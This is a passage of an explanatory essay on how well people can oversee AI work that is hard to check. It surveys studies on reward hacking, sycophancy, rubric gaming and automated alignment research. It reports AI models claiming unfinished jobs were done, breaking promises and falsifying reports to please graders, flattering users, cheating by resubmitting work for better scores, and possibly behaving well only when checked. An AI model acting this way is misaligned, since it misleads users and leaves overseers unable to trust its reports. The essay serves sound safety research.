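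He saw such problems mostly on large or difficult tasks, and on tasks that a program can't easily check. He expects them to be much less common in ordinary programming with a person closely involved. Having a second AI model review the work helps, especially if its instructions describe the kind of cheating to look for. But the first model's write-up often misled the reviewer, occasionally even when the reviewer had been told to look for the exact trick the first model used. Reviewers' ratings could also be a poor guide to progress, partly because runs that cheated achieved less but looked better. He estimates that prompts and reviews he tailored to his own projects solved about 80% of one problem and about 50% of a related one.

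Greenblatt suspects the cause is how developers grade hard-to-check tasks in training. If a grader penalizes visible failures but doesn't notice omissions, a model scores better by leaving out the part it would probably get wrong and not mentioning the omission. This would be an example of the selection effect, but his experience isn't enough to establish that it happened. He acknowledges that some failures may come from a lack of ability, and that he uses models unusually, often leaving them to work alone for long periods. Newer models have also replaced the two he describes.

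Greenblatt discovered some of the overselling only because he tried to use the results. In one case, a model ran a script to set up some new computers, the script failed with error messages, and the model reported that the job was done. Greenblatt found out when he started using the computers. He also thinks that models barely try on conceptual and writing tasks, but there he has to rely on his own judgment, because a poor essay doesn't produce an obvious failure when someone uses it.

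He gave about a 70% chance that these problems would be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45% chance that they would be virtually gone. He expects the versions that are easiest to notice and measure to improve first, because they get in the way of commercial uses. He thinks similar problems will very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking is not much easier than doing the work. If he is right, people will report fewer problems over time, partly because models have improved and partly because the remaining problems are harder to see.

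### Unfamiliar mistakes and shared ones

Bowkis and colleagues worry most about AI agents that do safety research, particularly those that gather evidence on whether the next, more capable model is safe to release. They expect training on human approval to concentrate the agents' errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. They add that AI models may make different mistakes from people, and that many copies of a model may make the same mistake.

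Reviewers have learned from experience what to look for in human work. Suppose an agent writes a test of whether a model secretly pursues its own goals, and names the file "scheming_test.py". If the model under test can see the file name, it may recognise the test and behave well. The name would take only seconds to change, but a reviewer may not think to check it because a human researcher would be unlikely to choose it. Many other unfamiliar mistakes, however, are obvious because no person would make them. Overseers will catch those, and training will make them rarer. The argument depends on mistakes that are both strange and easy to miss, and Bowkis and colleagues give examples of these but don't measure how common they are.

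Suppose ten papers each conclude that a new model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of containing a fatal flaw. If the flaws are independent, the chance that all ten papers are worthless is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If all ten rely on the same assumption about how models work, and that assumption has a 20% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are worthless is 20%. Someone who only counted the papers would be equally reassured in both cases. Human researchers share assumptions too, but ten teams of people differ more than ten copies of a model.

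Bowkis and colleagues support their case with errors that models already make, including false proofs, overselling and cheating on tests. People caught all of these, and Bowkis and colleagues agree that many current errors are fairly easy to catch. But known errors can't show how many others people missed. Better evidence comes from experiments in which the researchers know the right answers and the overseers don't, like the one with the hurried programming students.

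### Models that follow their grader

Besides particular mistakes, a model might learn the more general habit of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, such a model behaves just like one that follows the developer's wishes. Both get the same score, so training doesn't favour either.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, found a way to tell them apart. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that aimed to make it more capable and included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented memos, news articles and other documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means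 and company leaders who insist on honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences.

The swap matters because a model that learns only that the grader likes something may infer that everyone else likes it too. If the grader and the company's leaders want different things in the documents, the model can't satisfy both.

In the main test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, and then needed that tool to finish a programming task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

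| Version of o3 | Taught that the grader rewards finishing | Taught that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version already broke the promise at nearly the 87% rate before it learned from any documents. Teaching it that the company's leaders wanted honesty made little difference if the grader wanted the task done. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result, with a small difference for the early version and a large one for the late version.

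Højmark and colleagues also taught the models preferences about harmless style choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the grader's influence grew during training, while conflicts between other parties, such as users and company leaders, changed much less. The growth was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and uncertain on the other two. Deliberate training in reward hacking had a similar effect on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. Changing what the model had learned about the grader's preferences shifted its choices by an average of 33 percentage points before this training and 86 points after it.

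The experiment suggests that training can produce a model that would exploit a blind spot in its overseers if it found one. It doesn't show that o3 had learned such blind spots, because the researchers told it what the grader wanted. The exact figures call for caution because released models have safety training, o3 is more than a year old, and beliefs planted by invented documents may not work like beliefs that a model picks up in ordinary training.

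### Can people still check what models do?

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, thinks most current models behave fairly well and people can still understand what models do by reviewing it directly. He says reviewers sometimes need AI help because models do so much, though the work is still within human understanding. If a person can establish what happened, the developer can fix the problem and try again. He expects this to stop working when models are smarter than their overseers and their errors become too subtle to find.

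This is a reasonable answer to the claim that overseers are already helpless, but people don't check everything they could. The students in the programming experiment had ten minutes for each program and could probably have found more of the errors in a day. The participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study left 61% of the silent defects in place, even though the programs were short enough to read.

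Mathematics has also changed since Hubinger wrote. Nobody will review the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis line by line, and nobody needs to, because a proof assistant's kernel can check it. No comparable program can check strategic advice, so if models' reasoning about strategy becomes too complicated for human reviewers to follow, there may be nothing to replace them.

Hubinger focuses mainly on misbehaviour, such as cheating or blackmail, which people can usually recognise when they see it. Poor judgment is harder to recognise. The safety researchers in Baig and colleagues' study could read every proposal in full, but agreed with one another only about as often as chance would predict.

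Leike replies in *Alignment is not solved* that progress has been gradual and that misbehaviour has declined. Anthropic measures misbehaviour with automatic audits, in which one AI model puts another into a tempting situation and a third judges what it does. The results improved greatly between Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5 that November, and fairly simple changes to the training data had large effects. Leike expects models to become capable safety researchers through many small improvements, which would let developers adapt their safeguards along the way. He admits that the current situation is still "easy mode", because people can read and understand what today's models produce.

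Gradual progress helps only if developers notice the failures at each step before taking the next one. An attempt at blackmail is hard to overlook, so developers can deal with it in time, but a slight tendency to recommend fashionable strategies could go unnoticed through ten generations of models. Audits can also suffer from the selection effect, because if developers keep adjusting a model until the judge finds nothing wrong, the remaining faults will be ones the judge doesn't recognise.

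Leike calls the audits very imperfect, but says that other tests and users' impressions are consistent with their results. Opus 4.5 did very well in the audits, yet it is one of the two models that Greenblatt found overselling their work. Both accounts can be accurate, because a model can refuse to blackmail anyone and still claim to have finished a job that it hasn't.

### Does honesty carry over?

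Overseers wouldn't need to catch every error in advice if a model that learned honesty on checkable tasks stayed honest on tasks that are hard to check. Hubinger proposes a similar approach, in which developers would teach a model about all the traits they want it to have, train it to show the ones that are easiest to oversee, and hope the rest follow. He cites an earlier experiment in which he and his colleagues used invented documents to teach a model about a kind of AI that panders to reward models. When they trained it to show some of the habits in the documents, it picked up the others without further training. Those were bad habits, but good ones might spread the same way.

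Greenblatt's experience offers some support. When he asked a model directly whether it had followed all the instructions, it typically admitted at once that it hadn't, so an overseer can learn a lot just by asking. But a model that admits to skipping work only when asked is not very honest, and an overseer who suspects nothing may not ask.

The results from o3 are less encouraging. The late version kept its promise 91% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty, but only 13% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task. A tester who saw only the first result would have called it trustworthy. The experiment shows that a model's honesty under one grader can be poor evidence of its honesty under another. These versions had no safety training, so it doesn't show that deliberate training in honesty would fail.

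Dishonesty can also carry over from one kind of task to another. Hubinger reports that reward hacking during training has made models misbehave in other ways, though developers have found methods that reduce this. Learning to cheat on programming tests could therefore affect a model's advice.

Bowkis and colleagues doubt that skill on checkable tasks will carry over to tasks where human judgment is unreliable. Models' skill at writing, a fuzzy task, may owe little to training on mathematics and code, because people can judge most writing well enough to train models on it directly. They also point out that developers can't measure whether skill has carried over to a task if they can't evaluate performance on that task.

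Honesty may carry over more easily than skill. To report that it guessed a sales figure, a model must keep track of what it did, but it doesn't need the true figure. A model that always reported its guesses and omissions would eliminate much of the overselling that Greenblatt describes. But it could still honestly recommend a bad strategy, and if the overseer also found the strategy convincing, the model's honesty wouldn't expose the mistake.

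## When have failures of judgment come to light, and can more of them be made to?

Failures of judgment sometimes come to light quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT four days after the release began, because the model flattered people and agreed with them too readily.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company came to release the update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. The update combined several changes that had each looked like an improvement. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

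The new version then went through the usual checks and generally did well on prepared tests of behaviour. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. These users seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers who talk to each model before launch said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Nobody had specifically asked them to look for flattery, and none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to launch measured it. OpenAI launched the version on the strength of the good test results, despite these testers' concerns.

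The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

Users noticed ChatGPT's sycophancy without any tests. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes how it praised almost any idea uncritically and supported delusions and destructive plans. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* retells a case that Bloomberg reported, in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them.

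The model's enormous audience also helped. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's shorter first account, reports 500 million users a week. Suppose one user in a million receives an answer so absurd that they post it online. A trial with 10,000 users would have about a 1% chance of producing such a post, while 500 million users would produce about 500 in the first week.

The A/B test results and the complaints conflicted, though both came from users. This may be because people tend to rate flattery highly when it is directed at them, as they did in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, while a stranger who sees the same answer in a screenshot has no reason to feel flattered.

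Milder flattery is much harder to notice. The models in the same research sometimes sided with people whom an online community had judged to be in the wrong, and each of those answers might have looked normal to the person reading it. The researchers could see the pattern because they had many cases and the community's verdict on each.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let testers' doubts block a launch even when the figures look good. Both changes would probably have stopped the April update. They would be less likely to catch a model that slightly favours fashionable business strategies, since a tester could talk to it all afternoon without suspecting a problem.

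### The state lawsuits

On 14 October 2026, eight US states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws. According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), they allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia, and coached people to kill themselves or hurt others. They also accuse OpenAI of misleading the public about how well it tests the product. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) summarizes the states' allegations that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that people would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced some users' delusions.

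The states still have to prove these allegations. OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that it wants to work with states on industry-wide rules. It introduced a version for teenagers in August, and Fortune notes that all the incidents in the lawsuits may date from before then. The states doubt that the current version is any safer. Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, said in October that some of the teenage version's protections don't work as intended.

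*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states coordinated, used the same lawyers and filed complaints with large identical passages, so the eight lawsuits are not eight separate findings. The cases are also a poor guide to how often ChatGPT does harm, because lawyers look for conversations that ended badly, and some of its hundreds of millions of users would have come to harm in the same weeks without a chatbot. A transcript can still show that an answer was unacceptable. If a chatbot did coach someone to attack another person, an overseer should have rejected the answer, regardless of what would have happened otherwise.

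The conversations also left a written record that other people could examine. In June, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. It drew on a *Washington Post* analysis of 47,000 ChatGPT conversations, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. In those conversations, ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". That ratio is weak evidence on its own, since "yes" is the right answer to many questions, but nobody could have calculated it from spoken advice. Florida's complaint also quotes OpenAI's admission about the April 2025 update, then 14 months old.

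Suppose a chatbot is a little too quick to encourage people to leave steady jobs, and 5,000 people leave who would have been better off staying. No single answer in the transcripts looks outrageous. No family has suffered the kind of loss that leads a lawyer to read months of messages, and someone who can't find new work will probably blame the economy. The total harm could be larger than in a case that reaches court, and it might never be recorded.

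### Splitting an answer into claims

An organisation that doesn't want to wait for a scandal can try to check open-ended work independently, for example by splitting an answer into claims that somebody can look up.

Suppose a model advises a café owner to open a second branch by a railway station. It writes that 9,000 people use the station every day, that two nearby cafés closed last year, and that the new branch needs 120 customers a day to cover its costs. The owner can look up the station's passenger figures, ask neighbours about the closed cafés and redo the calculation. If the station turns out to have 900 passengers a day, the argument for the branch fails, however persuasive it was.

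Wei points out that checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. Checking a sample is faster, but if a memo contains 40 claims and two are false, a random sample of ten will miss both 56% of the time. It is better to check the claims that the memo's recommendation depends on most, though picking them out is itself a judgment.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extracted the factual claims from answers by a model in training. An AI judge scored the answers against checklists. The scores rose, but the answers also became much longer and contained more claims, including more wrong ones. The additional wrong claims give readers more errors to deal with, but they don't necessarily mean that the model became less careful. If 5% of its claims are always wrong, an answer with 20 claims contains one error on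 average and an answer with 80 contains four.

A memo can make a bad recommendation even if every claim in it is true. The memo about the café might leave out that the station will close for a year of repairs, and checking each sentence wouldn't reveal the omission. Splitting a task among people also doesn't give them knowledge that none of them has. In his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that a giant team of average online gig workers could evaluate a new result in string theory, even if someone divided the job into many small tasks.

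### Scoring answers against a rubric

A rubric can catch omissions because it lists what a good answer should contain. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used rubrics to train a small model on about 20,000 medical questions. A larger model wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each question, based on a reference answer. In the most successful version, an AI judge read the criteria and gave each answer a single overall grade. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, the trained model scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than a model trained by a judge that had no rubric.

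The rubrics depended on expert knowledge even though experts hadn't written most of them. In a separate comparison, training with model-written rubrics gave a HealthBench score of 35.9% when the rubric-writing model could see a reference answer and 32.0% when it couldn't. Human-written rubrics gave 34.8%.

GPT-4o-mini graded the answers both in training and in the HealthBench test, so a model that had learned to exploit the grader's weaknesses would have done well in both. The multiple-choice science questions, where the gain was up to 7%, are better evidence because they have an answer key.

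Mahmoud and colleagues later measured how easily a model can exploit GPT-4o-mini as a judge. They had three stronger models check its verdicts during medical training. Early on, all three rejected 39% of the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly marked as met, and by the end they rejected 65%. Often GPT-4o-mini had accepted an answer that met only one part of a two-part criterion. With a better judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

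A better judge doesn't help with faults that the rubric leaves out. When the three strong models compared medical answers using the rubrics, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubrics, they preferred the original, untrained model on 78.4%. They rated the trained model's answers as more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the points in the rubrics were for including something, and less than 9% were for avoiding a fault. An expert can fairly easily list the facts that belong in an answer, but there are far too many ways to mislead a patient to list them all.

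Adding up the points can also give a higher score to an answer that misses the most important item. Suppose a rubric for a baby's fever gives 5 points for telling the parents to go to hospital now, and 1 point each for ten smaller items. An answer that sends the family to hospital and covers three of the smaller items gets 8 points out of 15. An answer that never mentions the hospital but covers all ten smaller items gets 10.

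*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports this kind of trade in real training. The experiment tested a small model, Qwen3-4B, on two sets of criteria from HealthBench. Its score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on the detailed criteria, which resembled those used in training. Its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a set that physicians had agreed on and the training never used, which assesses whether an answer gets the main decision right for the particular user. Given only the words "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which required that the advice to seek care not be buried in text.

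The researchers partly remedied this by grouping related criteria and giving points only when an answer met every criterion in a group. In the invented example, suppose one group, worth 8 points, contains the advice to go to hospital and the three smaller items that the first answer covered, and a second group contains the other seven items. The first answer still gets 8 points, but the second answer now gets only 7. In the experiment, grouping the criteria and adding a rule against serious failures raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8. That is still well below the untrained model's 54.1, although the untrained model met fewer of the detailed criteria.

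An AI model, rather than a doctor, applied the physicians' criteria in these tests. Results can depend heavily on the choice of judge. When two AI judges compared answers to science questions without a rubric, one chose the untrained model's answer about 1% of the time and the other about 90%.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a judge a known bias and watch for when the model in training starts to exploit it. This way, they don't have to decide which judge is right. The method is useful for testing alarms, but a real judge's biases are a problem mainly because nobody has identified them.

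### Recording predictions and scoring them

Much strategic advice is hard to check when it is given but easier to check later. For example, if the café memo gives a 70% chance that the new branch will cover its costs within a year, the owner can compare the forecast with the accounts 12 months later.

One result is little evidence of how good someone's judgment is, but someone who keeps a record can score many forecasts together. A common method, the Brier score, takes the difference between each stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), squares it, and averages the results. Lower scores are better. If ten branches open and six cover their costs, an adviser who gave each a 90% chance scores (6 × 0.1² + 4 × 0.9²)/10, or 0.33. An adviser who gave each a 60% chance scores 0.24. Saying 50% every time, which takes no knowledge of the branches, would score 0.25,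 so the first adviser did worse than that. Ten forecasts aren't enough to rule out bad luck, so a fair comparison needs many more, as in Tetlock's tournaments.

Researchers can test an AI model's forecasts without waiting for events to unfold. Carlsmith suggests asking the model about events that happened after its training data ends. If the data stops in January, the model can forecast what happened between February and November, and researchers can score the forecasts the same day, as long as the model can't look up the news. Researchers can test overseers in a similar way. Two models argue for opposite answers to a settled question, and a person who doesn't know the answer picks a winner. If people usually pick the model that is right, the method deserves more trust on questions that are still open.

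Forecasts cover only part of what makes advice good. If the owner decides against the new branch, nobody will find out whether it would have covered its costs. An adviser who chooses the questions can score well by picking ones with nearly certain answers, so the client should choose the questions. Success on one-year questions may not carry over to decisions whose results take a decade to appear. No forecast would have settled what the dying man's daughter should have told him about the family business.

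### Turning a vague fault into a score

In April 2025 some of OpenAI's testers sensed that GPT-4o's behavior was off, but the company had no measure of the fault. Once researchers can measure a fault, they can work on reducing it, and AI models can do much of that work.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten faults, including sycophancy, deception and claims that a source doesn't support. They collected three to five existing tests for each fault. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 then spent up to 48 hours looking for ways to train the fault out of a small model. Each copy proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, received a score and tried again.

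On each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before).

A model that rises from 40% to 70% has closed half the gap to 100%, because (70 − 40)/(100 − 40) is 0.5. The researchers combined the tests with a geometric mean, which multiplies *n* scores and takes the *n*th root. Closing 60% of the gap on two tests and none on the third gives an overall score of 0, while closing 40% on all three gives 0.4. The agents therefore couldn't succeed by improving on one test and ignoring the others. This mattered because methods tuned to a single test didn't carry over to new ones.

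Each of the ten faults had one further test that the agents never saw, and their top-scoring methods improved results on all ten of these tests. The improvements mostly held up on larger models and in longer conversations designed to provoke the fault. The researchers also collected ideas for fixing seven of the faults from 28 people with experience in AI safety, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. This comparison gave the agents an advantage, because the people had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts and probably benefited from some luck.

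A second AI system found that agents had cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of the 39, an agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. The 2.4% rate includes only the cheating that was noticed. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection and that others might.

A larger limit is that researchers usually have to choose the part of a fault that has an answer key in order to measure it. Here, sycophancy meant giving in to a user's false belief, which a test can detect because somebody knows the truth. But a model could pass the test and still tell the café owner that a mediocre plan is inspired, since nobody has an answer key for how good the plan is. Chen and colleagues also point out that agents can't work on a fault that is too new or too rare for anyone to have written a test for it. Some faults may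 appear only after an agent has worked for days, so researchers can't try hundreds of remedies for them in a weekend.

### How far can this go?

Wei is optimistic that people can make many tasks easier to check by preparing in advance. Once someone has written an answer key for a competition problem, or enough tests for a program, anyone can check a new solution in seconds. Medical rubrics work similarly: physicians write the criteria once, and an AI judge can then apply them to thousands of answers. But whoever writes the key or criteria has to know what a good answer looks like, because any mistake in them will be applied to every answer checked.

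Carlsmith thinks the prospects for bringing more failures to light depend on how people evaluate a piece of work. He divides alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, into three kinds.

| Kind of research | How people evaluate it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | They see whether a measured score improved | Reducing sycophancy on a set of tests |
| Normal science | They compare ideas with experiments, or check the mathematics | Finding out whether training a model on insecure code makes it misbehave elsewhere |
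| Conceptual research | They think and argue, without a result to settle the matter in time | Judging an overall plan for making a superintelligent AI safe |

The work by Chen and colleagues is mostly of the first kind. Einstein's theory of relativity was a brilliant new way of thinking about space and time, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research in this sense, because physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions.

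He expects AI to become able to do the first two kinds of work reliably, and then to help people evaluate the third. For example, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who can't spot them, and see which kinds of AI assistance help them do so. They could also keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data and see whether physicists from other fields can reach those results with its help. He thinks such experiments are possible in philosophy because philosophers can often agree about individual arguments. The safety researchers in Baig and colleagues' study agreed much less about which proposals were good, so finding reliable answers to test against may be harder than he hopes.

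Carlsmith adds that people can evaluate both a piece of work and how it was produced. A detective may believe a suspect's detailed alibi partly because the suspect doesn't seem capable of inventing so much consistent detail. If the suspect were a superintelligence, the detail would be very weak evidence. Developers could train an AI model on easy physics problems, test whether it works honestly on harder ones they can still check, and use the result to estimate how it will behave on problems they can't check. This method fails if the model deliberately behaves well whenever it expects someone to check.

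In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, Griffin objects that the decisive test of some safety research is too dangerous to run, as with the full trial of a risky drug, and that safer tests reveal less. A drug that works in a petri dish may still fail in a patient. A company testing whether its AI can make money can move gradually from safe tests to real ones, because a failure along the way costs money or leads to a lawsuit, and the company can usually try again. But nobody can test whether a superintelligent AI is safe by releasing it and correcting it after a catastrophe. The safe substitute is to ask human reviewers whether the safety research looks good, and training on their approval tends to favour the mistakes they miss.

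Most advice isn't like this. The café owner can open the branch and find out, though the answer takes a year and depends partly on luck. Griffin's point applies to a few decisions with very high stakes. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish two ways those decisions could go wrong. Researchers might know they had failed to find a way to make the next model safe, in which case they could still hold it back. Or they might wrongly believe they had succeeded, and then they would have no reason to hold it back.

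Carlsmith and Griffin disagree less than they seem to. Carlsmith accepts that any argument that a powerful system is safe will be partly conceptual, because someone has to combine many separate results into one estimate of the risk. Griffin accepts that the answer depends on whether researchers can find tests that are both reasonably safe and reasonably direct. They still disagree about how much people can learn about a powerful system from tests on weaker ones. Engineers can approve a bridge without loading it until it collapses, because they understand steel well enough to calculate from small samples how the whole structure will behave. AI researchers have no equally reliable theory for predicting how a much more capable model will behave, so for now a good result on today's models is weaker evidence than a good result on a steel sample.
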